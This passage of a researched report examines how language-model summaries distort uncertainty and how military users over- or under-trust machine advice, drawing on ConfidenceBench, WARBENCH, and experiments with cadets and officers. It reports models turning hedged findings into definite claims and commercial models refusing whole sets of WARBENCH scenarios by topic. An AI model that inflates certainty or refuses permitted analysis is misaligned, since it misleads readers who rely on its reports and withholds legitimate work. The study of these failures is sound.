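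Developers can also train models to use hedges better. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that matches each level of a model's confidence to a phrase, based on the probabilities people usually assign to such phrases. But training for reasoning can make models less likely to decline to answer and more prone to confident hallucinations, according to results from AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

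Models sometimes refuse to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7 percent of the questions, but most refusals across the models concerned text from copyrighted books.

### How "possible" becomes "is"

A summarizer can also remove doubt that its sources expressed. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, studied this in 1,200 medical documents containing 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and "cannot exclude". Three models summarized the documents for the next clinician, much as one watch team briefs another. The summaries included about half of the findings. Of these, only 43 to 46 percent kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 42 percent became definite statements. When instructed to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level for 56 to 63 percent of the findings they included.

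These figures probably overstate the loss of doubt. About a third of the phrases were firm denials, such as "no pneumonia", and reviewers found that the program that collected the phrases was right only 82 percent of the time. But one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 78 percent of such phrases correctly when asked directly, so it could often identify doubt that it failed to keep when summarizing.

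In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, five models rewrote single sentences from science and medicine, and most of them raised the stated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The effect grew with repeated rewriting in medical text, where Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. An instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still changed the certainty.

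For whole radiology reports, the same study found that the level of certainty changed in only 2 to 5 percent of sentences, far fewer than Du and colleagues' results would suggest. But the study used a language model to judge whether each sentence sounded more or less certain, including sentences that had expressed no doubt, while Du and colleagues looked only at selected phrases and required an exact match in level. A staff should therefore expect most sentences to keep their level of certainty and pay particular attention to the few that contain a hedge.

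*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese health videos with model-written summaries. The summaries lost conversational hedges but generally kept formal ones, and sometimes contained more formal hedges than the transcripts did. If the same happens with radio traffic, a summary may keep "possible weapon" from a written report but drop a lookout's "I think" or "sort of".

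### Old reports in the present tense

A summary can hide uncertainty by changing the tense, even if it keeps every hedge. At 14:04 the radar placed the boat 7.0 miles from the harbor. If a model writes at 14:06 that the boat "is 7.0 miles out", it presents a past measurement as a current fact. At 24 knots the boat could have moved 0.8 miles in those two minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2 square miles. After ten minutes it could have moved 4 miles, and the area would be about 50 square miles.

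A confidence figure may not help. A model could correctly state 99 percent confidence that the radar reported 7.0 miles, and a hurried officer could read this as 99 percent confidence that the boat is 7.0 miles away now. The summary has to make clear which of the two the figure refers to and give the time of the measurement. Kumar's study of storm reports suggests that models often omit such details, since the model-written reports gave the date of their information less often than professional reports did. There appears to be no published count of how often models describe old sensor readings in the present tense.

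### One report counted twice

In the boat example, the radar reported a fast boat heading for the harbor, and the coastal station sent a message based on the same radar track. Suppose the officer put the chance of an attack at 5 percent before either report arrived. Suppose also that an attacking boat is six times as likely as a harmless one to produce such a radar report, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of six. Both numbers are invented.

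The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

| Evidence used | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 5% |
| Radar report | 0.053 × 6 = 0.32 | 24% |
| Radar report counted twice | 0.053 × 6 × 6 = 1.89 | 65% |

Given the radar track, the station would have sent the same message whether or not the boat was attacking, so the message adds no evidence. A summary that treats it as independent confirmation raises the probability of an attack from 24 to 65 percent, or from "unlikely" to "likely" in the terms of ICD 203.

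The error also offsets the effect of later evidence. Suppose a harmless boat is five times as likely as an attacker to turn away at 14:06. The turn should lower the probability that the boat is an attacker from 24 to 6 percent. An officer who had counted the radar report twice would still estimate 27 percent after the turn, which is higher than the correct figure before it.

Sources can also be partly independent. If the station's operator had looked at the boat through binoculars before sending the message, the message would deserve some weight, perhaps a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability would be 39 percent. A language model can distinguish these cases only if its input shows where each message came from.

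A model's earlier output can also resurface and look like confirmation. Writing about nuclear decisions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that generative AI output may shape wider assessments without attribution and that errors can spread between connected systems. He recommends that analysts disclose any use of such tools in assessments that support nuclear planning. His warning is based on experience, not measurement.

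### WARBENCH: missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what models decide when their information is poor. It uses 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Nine models had to draft a plan of action for each scenario. In one, government troops with 18 tank shells left must reopen a supply road past a rebel-held building next to a maternity hospital.

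Three language models graded the plans against checklists. Decision quality runs from 0 to 1 and covers the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and the protection of one's own troops. A separate compliance score measures how often a model respected the laws of war when a legal constraint applied. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84 for decision quality and 92 percent for compliance. The three small models scored between 0.17 and 0.22 for quality and between 31 and 39 percent for compliance.

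Li and colleagues then removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the sentences, or replaced the same shares of the tactical information with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Information supplied | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% removed | 0.82 |
| 40% removed | 0.74 |
| 60% removed | 0.52 |
| 40% replaced with contradictory reports | 0.48 |

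Contradictory reports reduced performance much more than the same share of missing ones. The score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40 percent of the information was contradictory. According to Li and colleagues, models tended to follow one line of reports and ignore the conflict. When much of the information was missing, models often based their plans on whatever simple figures remained, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification.

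For the boat, this would mean accepting the radar's 14:04 report of "inbound" and disregarding the drone's 14:06 report of "turned away", or the reverse. The summary would then not show that the reports differed.

WARBENCH also tested compression, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so the model fits on smaller hardware. Li and colleagues compressed only the three small models, which they ran on a gaming laptop.

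| Model | Precision | Decision quality | Compliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 16-bit | 0.22 | 35.0% | 28.5 s |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4-bit | 0.12 | 12.0% | 18.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16-bit | 0.19 | 38.5% | 31.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | 0.15 | 14.5% | 20.3 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16-bit | 0.17 | 31.0% | 26.8 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.10 | 7.5% | 17.1 s |

Compression cut compliance by more than half in all three models. This result matters for units that need a model that works offline. However, these models performed poorly even before compression, so the result does not show how well a much better model would perform once compressed.

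To test time pressure, Li and colleagues let the models write their full answers without a deadline, then checked how many had finished within five seconds. Almost none had at 16-bit precision, and fewer than 15 percent had at 4-bit. This measures the speed of small models on one laptop. It does not show how a model's judgment changes when it has less time, and the test involved no human readers.

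### How far can the WARBENCH scores be trusted?

The checklist for decision quality gives no points for stating uncertainty, pointing out a contradiction or asking for another report. A model that identified the conflict and recommended waiting could lose points for choosing no target. Part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 may also have been unavoidable, because the false reports replaced correct information. The claim that models follow one report and ignore the other comes from reading the models' answers, and Li and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

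Another weakness is that the three models that scored the plans, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared automated judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, and the two agreed 89 percent of the time on average. That check covered legal rulings, not the tactical scores in the tests of missing and contradictory reports. The experts who designed the checklists specialized in military law.

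Refusals in WARBENCH do not indicate uncertainty either. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4 percent of the scenarios, while the small models, which performed far worse, declined fewer than 2 percent. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union. The suppliers' rules on sensitive topics explain this pattern better than the difficulty of the scenarios does.

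WARBENCH gives good reason to test summarizers with contradictory reports, but its scores cannot be used as error rates for summaries. The models received long written descriptions and had to plan an operation, which is harder than stating that two reports disagree.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models have become better at stating probabilities, though not in every case. In ConfidenceBench, the Brier score improved from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.227. For GPT-5, moving from low to standard reasoning effort improved the score from 0.141 to 0.117. High effort scored 0.121, but the difference from standard effort is small enough that it could be due to chance. Staff who use the lowest setting to save time may therefore lose some calibration, though waiting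 for the highest setting may not improve on the standard one.

Larger models do not always preserve doubt better than smaller ones. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of science findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46 percent, slightly more than its smallest version. Always choosing the most probable next token, which makes a model's output more repeatable, increased the distortion.

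In WARBENCH, explicit reasoning raised decision quality by an average of only 0.02 and compliance by 3.8 percentage points across five models. Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality rose from 0.84 to 0.85. Li and colleagues report these gains for the standard scenarios, which give complete information, so it is unknown whether reasoning would help a model notice that two reports conflict. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026.

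## Do military users trust machine advice too much or too little?

Experiments have found both too much trust and too little. In a classic flight simulation, students followed a computer's wrong instructions about two-thirds of the time, even though they had correct instruments in front of them. Recent experiments with military participants suggest too little trust. American cadets seldom followed wrong advice, Israeli personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than a machine, and Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore a machine's labels. None of these experiments used summaries written by a language model. The American and Australian participants could also see the evidence, but a watch officer reading a summary often cannot.

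### Why people might trust a machine too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists call commission errors (acting on wrong output) and omission errors (missing what the machine did not flag). In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two reasons people might defer to machines. A ready answer saves mental effort, and a person who follows a machine can share the blame with it if things go badly.

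The classic experiment is reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students ran a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

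Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong or miss an event, but that the other instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct instructions and six wrong ones, and missed the other six events.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
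| 6 with no announcement | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 followed | not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the group with the aid scored higher overall, because it gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 article emphasizes that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which holds for the events where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpits. The value of such an aid depends on which events matter most. In the boat example, one missed turn could matter more than ten correctly reported speeds.

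The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, yet they still relied on it when it was wrong. People's stated trust in a machine is therefore a poor guide to how they use it. This limits what one can conclude from surveys such as the one in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, in which US officers rated hypothetical military technologies and questioned the merits of human-machine teaming.

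Skitka considered two explanations for the commission errors. People may stop checking other instruments once they have the machine's advice, or they may see that the instruments contradict the machine and trust the machine more. An officer who never opens the drone picture and one who sees the boat turning but believes the summary anyway make the same mistake, but a reminder to look would help only the first.

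The experiment tested students on a simple task in the 1990s, so its error rates do not apply directly to trained crews. The students also had to give the joystick constant attention, which left less for checking the gauges.

### Why a more accurate machine can make its errors harder to catch

Users have little reason to check a machine that is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review by Lyell and Coiera for the finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

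An officer who checks a better model's summaries less carefully can lose most of the benefit of the improvement. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model makes a serious error in 10 percent of its summaries, and a wary officer catches 80 percent of those errors. Two of every 100 summaries then mislead the officer. Now suppose a better model makes a serious error in only 2 percent of its summaries, but the officer has relaxed and catches just 10 percent of those errors. Then 1.8 of every 100 summaries mislead the officer, almost as many as before, even though the model makes one-fifth as many serious errors.

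Experience may not correct the officer's impression. At ten summaries a watch, the better model makes one serious error every five watches, but the officer notices only one every 50 watches. Based on the errors noticed, the officer would estimate an error rate of 0.2 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent.

An officer can reasonably check an accurate model's summaries less closely. If a thorough check takes two minutes, checking 100 summaries takes more than three hours and finds at most two errors on average. The officer shows automation bias only when checking less than the model's accuracy and the consequences of a mistake justify.

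### Why people might trust a machine too little

Statistical formulas often predict better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies on human health and behavior in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. Yet people often choose the human forecaster, and Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out why.

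In one experiment, 361 people played admissions officers who had to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Anyone who saw or made predictions also learned each student's true result. All of them then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

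Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake. They give the example of driving, where most people who choose a slow route think little of it, but many would stop trusting a navigation device that made the same choice.

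Other research suggests that military decisions are likely to provoke algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites work suggesting that aversion grows when a decision carries high risk and when people can't see how the algorithm reached its answer. Both conditions are common in targeting.

People develop the kind of aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied only if they see the machine's mistakes. Participants in that research learned the right answer after every prediction, but a watch officer may learn it late or never. If a summary calls a boat "armed" and a patrol finds fishing gear instead, the officer learns that the summary was wrong. But if a summary leaves out a boat's turn and the boat then disappears, the officer may never discover the omission. The officer could therefore come to distrust the model's warnings but still assume that its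 summaries leave out nothing important.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) combined the two ideas in an experiment on identifying aircraft, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

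Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most trials they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

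The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the visible features.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which they switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Trials that Kahn and colleagues counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
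| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two rates for following wrong advice, with different denominators. The rates of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for civilians are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. If the advice was wrong in half of these trials, cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 cases, or 7.8 percent, and civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18.0 percent.

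Kahn and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation. They analyzed 870 trials with wrong advice using a regression, a statistical method that let them adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI at the same time. They estimated that cadets went along with the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are more useful to a commander, who needs to know how often staff will go along with the machine when it is wrong.

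The study counted an error only if a participant switched to the wrong answer, so even these figures leave out cases in which the AI reinforced a human mistake. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch.

Calling the adviser an "AI" made little difference. Across all the advice, cadets switched in 6.5 percent of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1 percent with a human one, while civilians switched in 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. So the experiment shows how people respond to advice in general at least as much as how they respond to machines.

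Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still in progress, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no better than the other, which the cadets had no way of knowing. A supplier's assurance that a product is well tested could raise their trust in the same way, whether or not it is true.

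### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The cadets' aversion rate of 44.4 percent, more than ten times their rate of automation bias, may overstate how often they discounted correct advice. Kahn and colleagues measured aversion as a failure to switch when the advice was correct, but someone who already has the right answer has no reason to switch. This may also affect their conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

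Many of the 229 cases counted as "aversion" were probably cases in which the cadet and the AI agreed. If the AI was right in half of the 516 trials, these cases make up almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Yet in the practice rounds, cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The nearly equal rates for cadets and civilians therefore do not show that the two groups were equally averse.

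A better measure would include only trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, so that keeping the first answer would at least mean rejecting better advice.

### What explains the gap between cadets and civilians?

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues still consider the samples comparable because identifying an aircraft by its wings doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training.

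The argument about the task is convincing about skill, but experience with chatbots could change how people treat advice without changing how well they recognize aircraft. Every civilian answered in 2022 and every cadet in 2025, and Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to those three extra years. Because neither group answered in both years, no regression can fully separate the effect of the years from the effect of West Point. A new civilian sample would help separate them.

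The cadets were also better at the task. During practice, civilians got 52 percent of the pictures right, which is about chance level. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so the civilians' switching may have been sensible given what they knew. The regression adjusted for practice scores and found that they had no significant effect, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Other differences were that 72 percent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and that the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit.

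Kahn and colleagues did not train some cadets and leave others untrained, and they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Defense One (2026) therefore went further than the evidence when it presented the study as good news that cadets can learn appropriate skepticism toward AI. The study also did not test omission errors, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice.

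### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested people closer to real targeting work. The study rebuilt the interface and functions of a military system that supports targeting decisions. It then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

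*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

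The result challenges a common assumption in legal and ethical writing that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But lower approval doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment, because the people who hesitated were right if the proposed strike was a mistake. A preference for human sources also doesn't show that the machine's information was better.

According to the abstract, the added explanations led people to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. They also made people as willing to approve a strike based on the system's information as on an officer's. That willingness is an improvement if the recommendation is sound, but it could be dangerous if the explanation is detailed and wrong.

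The experiments also can't show how staff behave in a war, when they may have to assess many targets under orders. Press reports said operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected fighters in Gaza, had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, trust in the machine depended mainly on the rules and not on each operator's psychology.

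### Australian trainees and labels on a video

Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each watched 12 short videos and controlled a simulated remote gun with a mouse. In one series, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops. In the other, the stranger had a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

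Some videos carried labels like those from a computer-vision program, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had told them that the labels could be inaccurate.

The trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply correct decisions in roughly nine in ten of the sharper rifle videos but only three in ten of the sharper camera videos. A correct label could have prevented many of the mistaken shots at people holding cameras. The finding therefore looks more like a failure to use available help than healthy independence.

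However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the labels. It produced at most 972 decisions, split between two series of videos and two levels of picture quality, and the estimated effects have wide margins of error. The result is good evidence only against a very large effect in this setting.

### What could reconcile the findings?

The experiments differ in what people had to do and in what the researchers measured.

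| Experiment | What the machine supplied | What people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Instructions during a continuous task | Instruments that were always right | Students followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Kahn and colleagues | Advice after a first answer | Visible features of the aircraft | Cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information about a proposed strike | More detail in some cases | Personnel trusted human officers more, until they received more detail |
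| Dobos and colleagues | Labels on a video | The video itself | No detectable effect |

The students' high error rate was most likely due to divided attention. They had to steer continuously while watching for events, so the aid took over work that they had little capacity to do themselves. The cadets and the Australian trainees could concentrate on one picture or video at a time. A watch officer who follows several radio channels while reading summaries is more like the students.

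The timing of the advice probably matters too. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets for an answer before giving them advice, so following the machine meant abandoning a decision they had already made. The students in the flight simulator received the instruction while they were still finding out what had happened.

Higher stakes made the Israeli participants more cautious about the machine. In their scenarios, they could avoid harming civilians by refusing a strike. But at the harbor, an officer who disbelieves a warning may let an attack through, so high stakes could make that officer more willing to accept the word "armed". The Patriot crew in 2003 similarly accepted a false missile label because they thought they were under attack. None of the military experiments compared a situation like the strike scenarios with one like the harbor.

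A warning that the machine could be wrong does not explain the difference by itself, because Dobos and colleagues' trainees and Skitka's students both received one. The trainees seemed to ignore the labels, but the students followed the aid. Military training may have made the recent participants more skeptical, but their tasks also differed from the students', so one can't tell how much of the difference training explains.

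The form of the machine's advice may also affect how much users trust it. A label such as "rifle" can directly contradict what the viewer sees. An instruction tells the user what to do next, and a detailed file gives reasons to believe it. A written summary can do all three at once.

### Do these results apply to summaries?

The military experiments probably underestimate how far people rely on summaries. A cadet who had already identified an aircraft could compare the AI's answer with the picture and with their own. An officer who learns about a boat only from a summary has no picture or earlier judgment to compare it with. If the summary reads "closing on harbor", the officer may not know that a drone picture shows the boat turning away.

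Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI on targeting screens determines which options a commander sees, so some alternatives may be gone before the commander starts to weigh them. The article is commentary and does not measure how often this happens, but it identifies a problem that experiments with one fixed picture cannot detect.

Skitka's students missed 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce, even though the instruments showed them. If a summary leaves out the boat's turn, an officer with access to the drone feed might miss it more or less often than the students did, but an officer without access has no direct way to notice it. Skitka's experiment, which was not military, is the only one described here that measured omission errors.

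Algorithm aversion would also take a different form. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could use their own forecasts instead of the model's. A reader who rejects a summary of thousands of radar readings may have no practical substitute, especially if the staff has shrunk because software does the work. The reader might keep using the summaries but discount parts of them. For example, after two false reports of weapons, an officer might dismiss a third report that is true.

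Distrust of machines can protect readers from a machine's errors only if they know a machine was involved. The Israeli participants knew whether their information came from a person or a system, but the officials who received the false report about the Chinese ship did not know at first that a machine was involved, so any distrust of machines could not help them.

### Reliance on fluent text

Almost no direct evidence exists on how military readers respond to well-written but wrong summaries. Defense One reports that Americans are often willing to accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but answering a question is a different task from summarizing sensor data. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which officers received correct and incorrect model-written summaries of the same tracks, video and messages.

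Fluent text may be harder to question than a label on a screen. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI errors often look plausible. A false label on a clear picture of a boat can look wrong at once, whereas the sentence "Crew radioed 'get ready' after switching off transponder" gives no visible sign of its errors.

A summary also mixes claims of different quality. An officer who checks the speed and finds it correct may then trust the sentence about the crew's motive, although the correct speed is not evidence for the stated motive. In the West Point and Australian experiments, each piece of advice concerned one decision, so they could not show whether finding one claim correct leads people to trust another.

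When the system in the Israeli research gave more detail, personnel became as willing to act on its information as on an officer's. This suggests a further risk, because a language model can produce detail that the sensors don't support. A summary that gave three reasons for calling the boat hostile might persuade more readers than one that only called it hostile, even if all three reasons came from the same radar track.

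Readers might also become skeptical of such text as they gained experience with it. The cadets grew up with AI tools, and they were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the civilians. This conflicts with the uncritical reliance that CNN's sources described among younger analysts. The cadet result is the stronger evidence because it comes from a controlled experiment, while the description of analysts comes from unnamed officials. But the experiment was about aircraft silhouettes, and the officials were describing the kind of text that analysts now read and write at work.

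## What does a deadline do to the checking of a summary?

A deadline limits how many statements a reader can check. It also makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes in some tasks but not in others. In an experiment with logic puzzles, people working against a timer followed bad advice much more often, but cadets and officers in a simulated drone task did not. Most of the evidence comes from civilians doing short tasks on a screen. One experiment varied how long people could work with a language model but did not test whether they noticed the model's errors. No one appears to have published a count of the false statements readers catch in a model's summary under different deadlines.

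### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, and an officer needs 25 seconds to compare one claim with the report it is based on. Checking all 20 takes 500 seconds. An officer who must act within 180 seconds has time to check seven. If one claim is false and is equally likely to be any of the 20, the officer has a 35 percent chance of checking it. If two are false, the officer has a 59 percent chance of checking at least one of them and an 11 percent chance of checking both.

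Twenty-five seconds is a realistic figure. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge whether AI-generated answers about news articles were correct. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong, and nobody faced a deadline. The time people took per answer depended on what they could consult. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the study's averages for a summary of 20 claims, one of them false, with 180 seconds for checking.

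| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers spotted | Chance of checking the false claim | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 | about 74% | 20% | 14% |
| Three paragraphs picked by a search program | 33.0 | about 81% | 27% | 22% |
| An AI's explanation | 25.4 | about 40% | 35% | 14% |

In the same time, people with the AI's explanation could check almost twice as many claims as people with the whole article, but they would catch no more false ones because they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Faster checking therefore helps little if the checks are poor. These participants were not hurried, and people under a deadline might check faster and less carefully.

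The odds improve greatly if the officer can tell which claims matter. Suppose only five of the 20 claims could change the decision. Checking all five takes 125 seconds and leaves time for two others, so if one of the five is false, the officer is certain to check it. If the officer misjudges what matters and includes only three of the five among the seven claims checked, the chance of checking the false one falls to 60 percent.

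Choosing the right claims to check does not help a reader find an omitted event, such as the boat's turn at 14:06, because the summary contains no claim about it.

### How haste could change the way people check

These calculations assume that a deadline changes only the number of checks, but it may also change how people check. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) cites research finding that people with too little time work faster, skip information that seems less important and search less widely. They may also stick with one familiar method even when another would work better. A hurried officer might open fewer of the source reports and look only at matters the summary mentions. The officer might also hand more of the work to the model, for example by asking it what to do instead of reading the reports.

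Under a deadline, people could also accept a summary more quickly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) describe machine advice as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their judgment with some effort. Under time pressure, they may stop adjusting sooner. An officer who starts from "armed boat" might then never reach the more cautious reading, "long object, possibly a weapon".

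Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of a picture people looked at before deciding. Their 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray picture of a bag for guns and knives by moving a small window over it. When a bag contained no weapon, people with 5 seconds uncovered less of the picture, and they were worse at detecting weapons overall. Part of this is unavoidable because moving the window takes time, but the result still shows that a hurried "nothing found" can mean the person stopped looking earlier.

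### Planning missile strikes

Boussemart and colleagues tested whether planners hand more work to a program when they are short of time. Participants used StrikeView, software that lets a person and a program share the planning of missile strikes. They matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the program to propose a plan. The program's plans always met fixed requirements, such as the type of warhead, but were usually not the best possible, and the participants knew this.

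Each participant completed two scenarios. In one, they had five uninterrupted minutes to plan. In the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the mission priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The analysis covered 16 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Time pressure doubled the odds of using the program more often (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent, for example. The quality of the plans did not change significantly, and neither did the three common sequences of mouse actions that Boussemart and colleagues used to measure strategy.

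The cause of the extra calls is less certain than the researchers suggest. The new orders gave participants more work as well as less time, and people redoing a plan have a reason to call the program again even without a deadline. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in strategy or quality.

Some participants did the opposite. Several said afterward that they should have used the program when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to rely on an unfamiliar program that the researchers had described as imperfect. The participant who made the best plan under time pressure accepted the program's proposal and then reassigned two missiles. That is a good way to use a summary too, but it requires knowing which part to change.

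### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues deliberately included bad advice in their experiments, which therefore show more directly how time pressure affects reliance on AI. Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of cases, one that worked but was not the best in 20 percent, and a wrong one in 20 percent.

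In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of the conditions had no timers. In the other half, one timer counted down the 20 minutes and another showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Some people saw the AI's advice first, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got no advice. A fourth group got a random mix.

| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Bad advice followed, without and with timers |
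|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 and 44 | not applicable |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |

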